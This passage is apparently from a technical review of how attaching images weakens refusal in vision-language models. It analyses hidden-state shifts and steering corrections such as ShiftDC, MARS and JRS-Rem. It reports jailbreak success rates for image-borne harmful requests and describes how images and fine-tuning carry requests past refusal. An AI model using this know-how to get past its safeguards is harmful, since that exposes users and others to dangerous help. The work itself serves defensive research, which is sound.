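Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, studied two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V, all built on Vicuna. They took the top layer's hidden state at the last input token and plotted it in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Requests with an image formed a separate cluster from requests without one, whether the image was a photograph, a noisy version of it or blank.

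They also measured how often the models gave unsafe replies to 1,110 harmful requests from the VLSafe dataset. The typed text states each request in full, and the accompanying photograph is harmless. Llama 3.1 8B judged the replies. The last column shows the result after a correction that the next paragraphs explain.

| Model | Text only | With photograph | With blank image | With photograph, corrected |
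|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.9 | 61.5 | 56.9 | 3.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.7 | 31.8 | 38.5 | 0.8 |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.1 | 57.1 | 52.4 | 1.5 |

A blank image increased unsafe replies almost as much as a photograph did in two models, and more in the third, so the content of the image can't be the main cause (see premise 4). The effect was smaller on 330 typed jailbreak prompts, where a blank image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe replies from 12.7% to 23.9%.

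The correction, called CMRM, estimates the shift by running the model on the typed request alone and again with a meaningless image. It then adds the difference to the state for the original input:

h* = h(text, image) + α [h(text) − h(text, meaningless image)]

Here α sets the strength. (A later formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which is probably a misprint because it would push the state further from text.) The table shows the version that computes a separate difference for each request. Another version uses the first principal component of all the differences as a single vector for the whole dataset, and it also lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe replies, to 5.4%. But PCA usually finds the direction in which the differences vary most, so this vector may not match the average shift.

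CMRM left the models' ordinary abilities mostly intact, with scores on two tests falling by at most 2.2 points. The model usually refuses the typed request but often answers it when a blank image is attached, so the difference between its internal states in the two cases probably includes a component along the refusal direction. Adding the difference may have worked because it added that component, so CMRM's success doesn't show that leaving the text region is what weakens refusal.

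The same doubt applies more strongly to *VLM-GUARD* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested only LLaVA-1.5-7B. On 100 harmful instructions, attack success was 15% for text alone and 34% with a blank image. To find a safety direction, the method takes the differences between the states of harmful and harmless "how to" questions and extracts their main directions. With a single direction v of length 1, the correction is

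h* = h + αg(h·v)v

where the gate g is 1 if the state already leans towards "harmful" and 0 otherwise. The paper also describes projecting states onto the space at a right angle to these directions, which would remove the safety component, but this formula amplifies it.

The correction reduced attack success with the blank image to 6%. It also reduced attack success on text alone from 15% to 4%, where there is no image shift to undo, so it makes the model refuse more in general. The main results check the quality of replies only by perplexity, which measures how well another language model predicts the text, so a model that politely refused everything would score well.

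*VLM-GUARD* attributes the failure to a loss of separation between harmful and harmless questions. Its evidence is a PCA plot in which the two groups overlap more when a blank image is added. PCA keeps the directions with the most variation, and an image may add so much other variation that harmfulness no longer shows in the plot. The overlap could therefore increase even if the distance between the groups had not changed.

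### A shift towards "safe"

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) claim more specifically that an image moves the model's state in the direction that separates harmless text from harmful text. They worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, comparing each image input with a text version in which a caption replaced the image.

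They began with linear probes, trained at each layer to separate safe from unsafe inputs:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Accuracy in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Captioned text | Captioned text | about 90% |
| Images | Images | about 65% |
| Captioned text | Images | about 60% |

The probe trained on text classified about 95% of the safe image inputs as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones. Zou and colleagues conclude that images make the model overestimate how safe an input is.

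The 65% result can't come from a constant shift. If every image state moves by the same vector d, a linear probe's score becomes

w·(x + d) + b = w·x + (b + w·d)

so a probe trained on the shifted states reaches the same accuracy with a different offset. A drop from 90% to 65% means that harmful and harmless image inputs have become harder to tell apart with a linear rule. Either the model has lost the separation, or it took in less of the harm from the image than from the caption, in which case premise 1 or 2 fails. Only the probe trained on text and tested on images bears on a shift, and most of its errors do lie on the "safe" side.

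The direct evidence for a shift comes from comparing two vectors. The safety direction s is the mean state of safe text inputs minus the mean state of unsafe ones. The modality shift m is the mean state of unsafe image inputs minus the mean state of their captioned versions. The cosine similarity between m and s was above 0.7 for image inputs that got past the model's refusal and below 0.2 for those the model refused. A cosine of 0.7 is very high in a space with thousands of dimensions, because it means that about half of the shift's squared length lies along a single direction.

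Part of this effect could come from lost content, because a caption can make a harm more obvious than the picture does. The model's state would then look safer even if images had no shift in common. Two further measurements would help to rule this out. The first is whether images move harmless inputs by the same amount as harmful ones, as a constant shift should. The second is the effect of a blank image. Zou and colleagues tried this and found that blank images also moved harmful requests towards "safe", which supports a shift that comes from the presence of an image.

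Their correction, ShiftDC, removes the part of the shift that lies along s. For a single input, the shift is m = x(image) − x(caption), and the corrected state is

x̂ = x(image) − [(m·s)/‖s‖²] s

If we take the dot product of both sides with s, we get

x̂·s = x(image)·s − [x(image) − x(caption)]·s = x(caption)·s

The corrected state therefore has exactly the safety coordinate of the captioned version. ShiftDC is the narrow kind of patching described earlier, which copies one coordinate from a text run. Because it copies a different value for every input, it would repair both lost separation along s and a constant shift, so we can't infer from its success which one caused the failure. Its success does bear on premise 1, because the model writes the caption itself. Where the correction restores refusal, the model must have been able to describe enough of the harm.

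The table shows keyword-based attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B. ECSO, an earlier method, has the model check its own reply and, if the reply seems unsafe, answer again from a caption of the image.

| Test | Unmodified | ECSO | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, pictures | 45.4 | 40.3 | 38.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, rendered text | 69.3 | 43.0 | 39.7 |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 70.5 | 48.8 | 43.6 |
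| FigStep, rendered text | 62.4 | 9.7 | 8.5 |

The plain text version of MM-SafetyBench had an attack success rate of 49.2%, so there was no gap here between text and pictures alone. ShiftDC brought the rates for all three image types below the text rate, so it did more than cancel a difference between text and images. ECSO, which also relies on captions but does not edit hidden states, achieved most of the same improvement. ShiftDC preserved the model's ability better. On MM-Vet, a test of open questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 30.4 with ShiftDC, 30.5 without it, and 25.4 with ECSO.

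### Lost separation

Guo and colleagues argue that an image weakens the refusal direction itself, which they call Safety Geometry Collapse. They tested this on three models that accept text, images and audio: Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B.

They computed the refusal direction r from harmful typed requests only, subtracting the model's mean state on requests it answered from its mean state on those it refused. Both groups are roughly equally harmful, so r should reflect refusal more than harm. The requests came from AdvBench, whose plainly worded instructions most chat models refuse, so the mean for answered requests may come from few examples. Directions computed separately for each modality were very similar, especially at the last layer.

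For the modality shift, which they call drift, they took 472 harmful requests in text and in several other forms. They averaged the differences between each non-text state and its text version, then removed the component along r:

g = g_raw − [(g_raw·r)/‖r‖²] r

The coordinate along g measures how far an input's representation is from text, and the coordinate along r measures how strongly it is shifted towards refusal. Images were further from text than audio was.

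To measure how well refused and answered inputs separate, they binned inputs by drift and calculated a silhouette coefficient for each bin from the coordinates along r. For each input, let a be its average distance to the other inputs in its own group (refused or answered) and b its average distance to the inputs in the other group. The coefficient is the average of (b − a)/max(a, b) over the inputs in the bin. It is close to 1 when the groups are well separated and close to 0 when they overlap. In all three models, the coefficient fell and attack success rose as drift increased.

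A constant shift can also produce this pattern, without any loss of separation, because requests are grouped by whether the model answers or refuses them. Suppose five harmful requests have refusal coordinates of 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10. With the boundary at 5.3, the model answers two of them, and the silhouette coefficient is 0.78. If all five move down by 3, to 0, 1, 5, 6 and 7, the distances between them stay the same, but the model answers three and the coefficient falls to 0.39. The measurements don't rule out such a shift, because inputs with more drift along g may also have moved along r.

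The better evidence comes from an intervention. Guo and colleagues subtracted the drift at every layer while the model processed the input:

h′ = h − λg

Attack success generally fell as λ increased. Subtracting g is a stronger test than adding the refusal direction r. Arditi and colleagues found that adding r makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so a lower attack success rate after adding r is weak evidence about the original failure. Subtracting g doesn't change the refusal coordinate at that layer, because g·r = 0 and therefore h′·r = h·r. Any increase in refusal has to arise in later layers.

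That is also why the intervention can restore separation even though re-centring could not in the toy model. The subtraction moves all states at one layer by the same amount, but later layers process the moved states differently. In Qwen3-Omni, refused and answered inputs became easier to separate along r after the corrected states passed through later layers. If a constant correction can do this, information about the harm must have survived elsewhere in the image state.

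Subtracting a vector at a right angle to r could still directly add some refusal, because a change at one layer carries over to the next, where Guo and colleagues use a different r. For example, a vector at a right angle to r in layer 20 may have a component along r in layer 21. A useful control would be to subtract random vectors of the same length, also at a right angle to r, to see whether any large disturbance makes the model refuse more.

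### What the correction costs

A small λ sometimes improved the models' performance on harmless tasks, but a large one damaged it. Guo and colleagues therefore developed ReGap, which adjusts the strength for each input. (It is unrelated to the REGAP training penalty of Yang and colleagues.) It runs the model once normally and once with a weak correction of λ = 0.1, then measures how much the correction changed the refusal coordinate at a chosen layer:

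S = (h_corrected·r − h_original·r)/‖r‖

The final run uses a stronger correction if S is above a threshold and a weaker one otherwise. The weak correction is meant to move harmful inputs towards refusal while having little effect on harmless ones. The table compares ReGap with adding the refusal direction at a fixed strength. Attack success is the average on Omni-SafetyBench, counting only requests that the model's reply showed it had understood, which keeps the measure consistent with premise 1. OmniBench tests reasoning about images and sound together.

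| Model | Measure | Unmodified | Adding refusal | ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Attack success | 65.7 | 3.3 | 20.8 |
| | OmniBench accuracy | 32.4 | 15.0 | 34.8 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Attack success | 64.1 | 19.0 | 27.8 |
| | OmniBench accuracy | 47.8 | 30.4 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Attack success | 54.5 | 25.5 | 27.5 |
| | OmniBench accuracy | 48.8 | 35.6 | 49.6 |

Adding refusal prevented more harmful answers but lowered accuracy on OmniBench by 13 to 17 points. ReGap barely lowered scores there or on two other tests of ability, where the largest drop was 0.8 points. But the comparison is not quite fair, because only ReGap adjusts its strength for each input. In most settings, S correctly identified at least 91% of the harmful inputs and 97% of the harmless ones. For harmless images, the weaker setting in the two larger models is λ = 0, which means no correction. Much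 of the preserved ability may therefore come from recognising harmless inputs and leaving them uncorrected, and a refusal baseline with the same selection might also preserve it.

The harmless inputs used to set the threshold came from a general instruction dataset, so S may partly separate the datasets by style. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a harder test. All nine thresholds are negative, so an input can receive the stronger correction even if the weak one moved it slightly away from refusal. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the model recovers its own refusal.

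In MiniCPM-o, attack success on recordings fell from 57.6% to 14.2%, but subtracting drift can't have caused that improvement unless the settings listed by Guo and colleagues contain a mistake. For audio, they list a stronger setting of 0 and a weaker one of −0.10, and the negative setting would push inputs further from text. The gains also varied between tests. On images in Omni-SafetyBench, the source of the calibration data, MiniCPM-o's attack success fell from 86.4% to 30.6%, but on MM-SafetyBench it only fell from 69.8% to 65.4%.

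Guo and colleagues also tested ShiftDC, and it damaged their models' understanding of audio. Accuracy on MMAU, an audio test, fell from 66.0% to 3.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 76.2% to 29.2% in MiniCPM-o. They attribute this to ShiftDC's failure to correct the drift itself. However, the damage may be specific to their version of the method. They replaced Zou and colleagues' direction between safe and unsafe text with their own refusal direction, and they applied the method to audio, which Zou and colleagues had not designed it for.

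### Refusal directions from text, used on images

A refusal direction computed from text can still help tell harmful images from harmless ones, so images do not remove all separation along it. D'Incà and colleagues tested this on recent models. They computed the direction from 100 harmful instructions and 100 ordinary ones, keeping only the harmful ones that the model refused and the ordinary ones that it answered. They then steered the models along this direction while the models captioned safe and unsafe images. At most layers, steering made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones.

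But steering also made the models refuse many safe images. At layer 10 of Gemma 3 4B, it led to refusal of 96.4% of them. D'Incà and colleagues traced this to the states before steering, which in Gemma 3 already pointed strongly along the refusal direction for both safe and unsafe images. Their steering rule amplifies this component, so it pushed both kinds of image towards refusal.

The separation score is the average cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the model's states for unsafe images, minus the same average for safe images. It was close to zero in Gemma 3 and low in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Subtracting the average state for images of random plain colours from every image state raised the score in all three models.

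However, image states can have a low cosine score and still be far apart along the refusal direction. Suppose two states have coordinates (3, 1) and (−2, 1), with the first coordinate measured along that direction. Their cosines with it are 0.95 and −0.89, so the score, the difference between them, is 1.84. Adding (9, 4) to both states gives (12, 5) and (7, 5), with cosines of 0.92 and 0.81 and a score of only 0.11. The distance along the refusal direction is 5 in both cases. A constant shift can therefore lower the score sharply without reducing this distance, and re-centring can restore the score without adding any information about harm.

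Refusal rates provide better evidence. D'Incà and colleagues built re-centring into a steering method called MARS, which amplifies refusal only if the re-centred state points towards refusal. The strength of the amplification depends on the distance from that state to the nearest average of refused or answered text prompts. The table shows the percentage of safe and unsafe images that each model refused to caption.

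| Model | Unmodified: safe / unsafe | MARS without re-centring: safe / unsafe | MARS: safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 / 18.2 | 4.0 / 26.4 | 1.3 / 43.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 / 0.2 | 99.2 / 97.1 | 7.3 / 68.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5 / 11.2 | 63.9 / 72.8 | 10.3 / 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 / 14.2 | 14.8 / 97.9 | 2.2 / 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 / 22.9 | 5.3 / 66.4 | 0.6 / 51.1 |

Molmo2 shows the effect most clearly. Without re-centring, the method couldn't distinguish safe images from unsafe ones, but subtracting one average fixed most of the problem. Eight coloured images were enough to estimate that average. We would expect this result from a constant shift, and the subtraction would not have worked if the separation between safe and unsafe images had disappeared. The results for Molmo2 and InternVL3.5 therefore suggest that the separation is not completely lost, although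 some of it could be. These two models still failed to refuse about 30% of unsafe images.

MARS also raised refusal rates on requests for harmful help, not just on harmless tasks like captioning. D'Incà and colleagues paired harmful images from HADES, which include a written cue, with a neutral request to explain how to perform the activity shown. MARS raised the refusal rate from 17.2% to 95.8% in Molmo2 and from 62.0% to 98.3% in Qwen3-VL. On videos with harmless typed prompts, it raised the rate from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5.

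MARS preserves ability in most of these models. Accuracy on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, changed by at most 0.1 points in four of them. But in Qwen3.5, it fell from 50.8% to 38.2%, and accuracy on the harder MMMU-Pro fell from 35.6% to 24.5%.

None of this shows that the shift causes these models to answer harmful images. MARS uses the re-centred state only to decide which inputs to steer and by how much. It then adds refusal to the original state, which leaves the shift in place. A direct test would subtract the average for coloured images from the state itself, without steering, and measure whether refusal of harmful images recovers.

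### Towards refusal or away from it

Zou and colleagues found that images move states towards "safe", while D'Incà and colleagues found that image states lean towards refusal. Both findings can be true because they use different reference points. In the toy example of a shift towards "safe", the photographed burglary request has coordinates (5, 1). It is 3 points further from refusal than the typed request, but measured from zero, it points almost exactly along the refusal direction, with a cosine of 0.98.

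| Study | Text prompts that define the direction | Reference point for image states |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Safe and unsafe, with captions | The same input with a caption |
| Guo and colleagues | Harmful and refused, harmful and answered | The same request as text |
| D'Incà and colleagues | Harmful and refused, ordinary and answered | Zero, then plain coloured images |

The models' behaviour also suggests that an image can lean towards refusal, in the sense of D'Incà and colleagues, without crossing the boundary at which the model refuses. Their unmodified models refused at most 0.5% of safe images, and the rate would have been much higher if the lean had carried those images across. Guo and colleagues' analysis can't settle the question, because they first removed the component of the drift along the refusal direction.

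The choice of prompts could reverse the sign even with the same reference point. For example, if an image shifts the model's state by (−1, 2), the state moves by −1 along the direction (1, 0), away from refusal. Along (0.6, 0.8), it moves by −0.6 + 1.6 = +1, towards refusal. The cosine between these two directions is 0.6, and Joad and colleagues found similar values between different refusal directions in a single model. Two studies could therefore report opposite signs for the same shift in the same model, even if each used a reasonable refusal direction.

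The difference in sign may also come from the models themselves. Zou and colleagues measured the shift in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, whereas D'Incà and colleagues analysed the raw states of Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, so we can't compare the two results on the same model. The blank canvas made LLaVA-1.5 refuse less and Qwen3-VL-8B refuse more, as we would expect if images push the older model towards answering and the newer one towards refusing.

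If so, displacement plausibly explains why LLaVA-1.5 answers harmful requests accompanied by an image, but it is a poor explanation for Qwen3-VL. D'Incà and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL refused 94.7% of the HADES inputs when the typed text stated the harmful request, and 62.0% when the same images came with the neutral request. Both conditions included an image, so the presence of an image alone can't explain the difference.

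## Recognising harm without refusing

A model could recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway, in which case premise 5, that recognised harm leads to refusal, would be false. This recognition-without-refusal account assumes that recognition and refusal are separate events inside the model. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) defines recognition as the ability to assess whether an instruction is illegal, unsafe or potentially harmful, and refusal as the decision to withhold a response after that assessment.

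Suppose we could read each event from the hidden state as its own coordinate. The table shows four patterns we might find.

| Input | Harmfulness | Refusal | Reply | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary request, typed | High | High | Refuses | Ordinary refusal |
| Burglary request with an image | High | Low | Answers | Recognition without refusal |
| Burglary request with an image | Low | Low | Answers | Failure to recognise the harm |
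| "How do I kill a frozen program?" | Low | High | Refuses | Refusal without recognition |

The model answers both requests that come with an image, so we can tell which failure occurred only from the harmfulness coordinate. That coordinate is useful only if we don't compute it from refusals, because a direction from answered to refused prompts would give most answered prompts a low score, whether or not the model had recognised the harm. We also need evidence that the model uses the information about harmfulness, which a probe alone can't provide.

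### Separate directions in text models

Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so researchers can't use most prompts to distinguish recognising harm from refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, therefore studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on text only.

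They read the hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the prompt, after the template markers. At each position, they compared the exceptions with the average states of the ordinary cases:

score = cos(h, mean of refused harmful prompts) − cos(h, mean of answered harmless prompts)

At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered mostly scored above zero and harmless requests that it refused mostly scored below zero, so the states grouped by harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, the pattern reversed and the states grouped by whether the model refused. The template markers between these two positions also affect the decision. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, Llama 3's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%, and the rates of the other two models fell by about 15 and 17 points.

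Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the model's mean activation for harmless prompts from its mean for harmful ones, both taken at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, this direction had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction, which is taken at the end of the prompt. To test whether the two directions have different effects, they added a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model therefore had to give an affirmative answer, not a refusal, when it recognised harm. Steering harmless instructions along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

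The change to "Certainly" is hard to explain if the harmfulness direction merely encodes refusal. The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless instruction, but a push towards refusal would also tend to produce it, so the model's judgement could have changed without affecting the answer. The matching test on harmful instructions has the same problem, because steering away from refusal makes "Certainly" more likely, and that is already the correct answer.

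Without the added question, steering along the harmfulness direction also caused refusals. At the best layer, it made Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless instructions. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, it was much less effective than steering along the refusal direction, so recognising harm may be less strongly linked to refusing in those models.

Training can also weaken the link between recognising harm and refusing. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score at the end of the instruction hardly changed. Image training could in principle have the same effect, leaving a model that refuses less but still recognises harm. However, Zhao and colleagues also found little change in the refusal representation, even though the models refused less, so a stable score doesn't guarantee that a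 model still uses the representation as it did before.

### How recognition leads to refusal

Later studies followed the two directions through the layers of text models. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B the directions are most similar around layer 12 of 32 and diverge most between layers 20 and 28. *Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extracted the directions differently, partly by switching off attention heads involved in refusal. It found that the directions were nearly opposite in early layers but, like *HARC*, found little relation between them in deep layers.

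A low similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions allows recognition without refusal but doesn't demonstrate it, because an MLP can read harmfulness from one direction and write refusal in the other even if the two are at a right angle. *Knowing without Acting* gives more direct evidence that recognition doesn't always lead to refusal, even without an image. It steered three models towards recognising harm in 100 ambiguous prompts. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B refused about 93 to 94% of the prompts that they now interpreted as harmful. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 9.5% of the prompts that it now interpreted as harmful, and answered the rest with harmful content and a warning.

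In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) examined the step from recognition to refusal in 18 pairs of text models, each made up of a base model and its developers' instruction-tuned version. They trained probes on what attention and the MLP each add to the hidden state, and measured how much each addition raised a refusal score of the same form as Foo and Lee's margin G. Attention in early layers contributed most to separating harmful from harmless prompts, while late MLPs contributed most to raising the refusal score for harmful prompts.

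The further training did not systematically make harm easier to detect, but it strengthened the MLPs' contribution to refusal in all 18 pairs. A probe can therefore detect harm even in a base model, before the training that teaches refusal. So a probe's success at detecting harm in a vision-language model is weak evidence that the model treats the harm as a reason to refuse.

To test whether attention affects refusal through later MLPs, Weng and colleagues took the output of selected attention layers for a harmful prompt and inserted it into the run for a matched harmless prompt. They then repeated this while resetting selected later MLP outputs to their original values. For three of the models, the table shows how many of 100 harmless prompts each refused.

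| Model | Unmodified | Attention outputs inserted | MLP outputs also reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, information from attention evidently affects refusal largely through later MLPs. Resetting randomly chosen later MLPs also reduced the effect on the refusal score, but by a smaller amount, so the experiment doesn't identify a single place where recognition becomes refusal. In Qwen3.5, the inserted outputs did not change the number of refusals.

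Refusal may also appear concentrated in late layers partly because the score measures refusal in terms of output words. Late layers may just turn an earlier decision into words, which would fit the large effect of mid-layer ablation in Foo and Lee's speech model.

Other evidence suggests that what a model computes after recognising harm can determine how it responds. *SafeDepth* (2026) gives examples in which a probe at layer 16 strongly identified a prompt as harmful, but one later decision about the model's execution path reversed whether the answer was safe. In six Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering, Weng and colleagues found that the MLPs' contribution to refusal stayed weak during the reasoning and jumped just before the answer. Most image studies take measurements at the last prompt token, which may miss much of the refusal decision in such models.

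### Harmful text with an image

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the recognition-without-refusal account to images in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. They mainly studied explicitly harmful inputs, which avoid the problems of rewording and ambiguity described earlier. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B on 7,290 harmful inputs from HADES and MM-SafetyBench and 3,000 harmless inputs from LLaVA's training data. Each harmful input paired a typed harmful request with a related picture, an image of harmful keywords, or both.

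Their argument has four steps:

- Harmful requests that the model answers have different hidden states from harmless requests, so the model has recognised the harm.
- Many of the harmful answers contain warnings, which also suggests recognition.
- The image moves harmful requests from a state in which the model refuses to one in which it answers.
- Removing this movement restores refusal, so the movement causes the failure.

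Wei and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token. In the middle and deep layers, the probes almost perfectly separated harmless requests, harmful requests the model refused, and harmful requests it answered. The difference between refused and answered requests is unsurprising, because this state determines the start of the reply. The difference between harmless requests and answered harmful ones is more informative, since the model answers both.

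However, the harmful text was still in the prompt, so the probes may show only that the model had processed it. That would still be useful, because it would mean that the image had not erased the request. But the probes may not show even this, because the harmless inputs came from a different dataset, and ordinary questions about photographs differ from the harmful requests in style and topic. Harmless requests for instructions, such as how to paint a front door, would be a better comparison.

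The evidence from warnings depends on a list of keywords that includes "illegal" and "unethical", but also stock phrases such as "please note that" and "it is essential to". In one published answer, "it is essential to" introduces advice on avoiding detection, although the same answer states that hacking is illegal. Models may also have learned to end advice with a caution as a matter of style. To rule this out, we would need to know how often the same phrases appear in answers to harmless requests.

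Even a real warning doesn't show that the model recognised the harm before it began to answer, because a model that warns at the end may be responding to what it has just written. Chua and colleagues found that text models represent harm while they write a harmful answer, sometimes after failing to represent the prompt as harmful.

### Removing the shift towards answering

To measure the movement caused by the image, Wei and colleagues first computed a direction from refused to answered harmful inputs:

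d = [mean(answered) − mean(refused)] / ‖mean(answered) − mean(refused)‖

They then ran each input with and without its image and measured the difference along d:

s = [h(text, image) − h(text)]·d

In the middle and deep layers, answered harmful inputs had larger shifts than refused ones, while harmless inputs had shifts near zero. But d is defined by whether the model answered or refused, so the average of h(text, image)·d is higher for answered inputs in the data used to compute it. The average shift will also be larger for answered inputs unless the text-only states differ by just as much along d. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about why the model answered.

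The interventions provide better evidence. The correction, JRS-Rem, removes the shift when s is more than 0.2 times the length of the whole change caused by the image:

h* = h(text, image) − s d

At a single layer, this gives h*·d = h(text)·d. Like ShiftDC, the method thus copies one coordinate from a text run, but it uses the original text without a caption. The table shows attack success rates before and after the correction, for inputs that all included a picture with harmful words.

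| Model | Harmful text, HADES | Harmful text, MM-SafetyBench | Neutral text, HADES | Neutral text, MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9 → 12.4 | 81.4 → 11.7 | 67.0 → 35.3 | 67.2 → 19.1 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7 → 2.1 | 73.1 → 5.1 | 66.8 → 9.2 | 62.3 → 12.9 |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7 → 6.1 | 73.1 → 5.7 | 67.7 → 3.6 | 47.7 → 12.6 |

In LLaVA-1.5, removing a component of the same length along a random direction changed attack success on harmful text by less than 1 point, so the improvement doesn't come from disturbance alone. Wei and colleagues computed d from 50 answered and 50 refused HADES inputs, but directions computed from two other datasets worked about equally well. These results show that the coordinate along d affects whether the model refuses.

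Wei and colleagues' results don't show that the model recognised the harm. For harmful text, the correction restores the coordinate that the typed request had without an image. This should help if the image moved the model's state away from refusal, as the displacement account claims. Both accounts could be true, because an image could lower the refusal coordinate without changing the harmfulness coordinate. To show this, Wei and colleagues would have needed to measure a harmfulness direction that does not depend on refusals, with and without the image.

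The results for neutral text are more surprising. Here the correction returns the coordinate to its value for an innocuous instruction, such as one to demonstrate an unspecified activity. The typed text alone gives the model little reason to refuse, so the correction can't simply be restoring a refusal that the image suppressed. The rest of the state may still contain information about the harm in the image, which leads to refusal once the shift is gone. This would be evidence that the model recognises the harm, at least in images that contain harmful words.

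The correction might instead have spoiled the answers, because the scoring counted every reply not judged a successful jailbreak as a refusal, including spoiled ones. The models' ability scores barely changed, but this is weak evidence against spoiling because the threshold left most harmless inputs uncorrected. With the threshold at zero, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 64.0% to 59.3%, so correcting more inputs lowers accuracy somewhat but doesn't ruin the model's answers in general.

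The shift also depended on what the image showed. When Wei and colleagues reduced the noise covering a harmful picture, the shift grew and LLaVA-1.5 gave more harmful answers. Pictures that more closely matched the same typed request had the same effect. If the model recognised harm in the picture and this pushed it towards refusal, clearer pictures should have made it refuse more. Either the model did not recognise the additional harm, or something else about a relevant picture outweighed the push towards refusal. For example, the picture may have made it easier to start an answer by giving the model something to describe.

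These failures are much rarer in some newer models. Before any correction, attacks that paired harmful text with a picture succeeded only 2.4 to 7.0% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B, depending on the benchmark. The strongest evidence for this explanation therefore comes from models that fail on a kind of input that at least one recent model usually handles well.

### Harm carried by the image alone

The near-perfect separation in this study seems to conflict with the low probe accuracy that Zou and colleagues found for images. Both studies tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. A simpler explanation is that the inputs differed. Wei and colleagues kept the harmful request in the text, whereas the inputs behind the low accuracy relied on the image to convey harm. LLaVA-1.5 may represent harm clearly when it is in the typed text, but less clearly, or often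 not at all, when it appears only in the image. Both results would then be correct, and the recognition-without-refusal account would explain only the failures on harmful text.

A model may still recognise harm even when its representations of harmful and harmless prompts are hard to separate. Zhao and colleagues warn that a harmful prompt may resemble harmless ones at the last token because the model is about to answer them all. The harm might still be detectable earlier, at the end of the instruction. A linear probe could also miss information that the model stores in another form.

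Some newer models react to harmful images to some extent. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) found that harmful images moderately increased the late-layer signal along the refusal direction in Qwen3-VL-32B, but less than harmful text did. The model may have recognised less harm in the images, or it may have recognised as much harm but linked it less strongly to refusal. A measurement along the refusal direction can't distinguish these two explanations.

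The account also does not easily explain why the models tested by Li and colleagues refused rendered text more often than harmful pictures under the same neutral instruction. If a model recognised the harm equally well in both, it would have to refuse less reliably after recognising harm in a picture than after recognising it in rendered text. The work on text models gives no reason to expect this. A more natural explanation is that the models recognised harm less well in pictures, although Li and colleagues did not measure recognition separately.

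A photograph of a burglary shows a harmful act, but the user makes a harmful request only by asking for the steps. A model could recognise the burglar without representing the instruction as a request for help with a burglary. In vision-language models trained to refuse such combinations of picture and instruction, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, found that directions that accurately detected the combined harm did not control refusal. To show that premise 5 has failed, we would therefore need to find a harmfulness signal for the picture and its instruction, and also show that the same signal leads to refusal when the request is typed.

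## Whether refusal responds to harm or to words

Premise 6 is that the refusal a model learned from text responds to harm rather than wording. According to the wording account, safety training tied refusal to words and phrases common in harmful requests. The account's distinctive prediction is that the model refuses images more often when it can read more harmful text in them, even if it understands text-free pictures equally well.

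Li and colleagues found that all ten models refused written requests in images more often than harmful pictures, which fits part of this prediction. But they didn't check whether the models understood both equally well. Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of harmful pictures under a neutral instruction, so a strict version of the account, in which only words trigger refusal, is false for that model.

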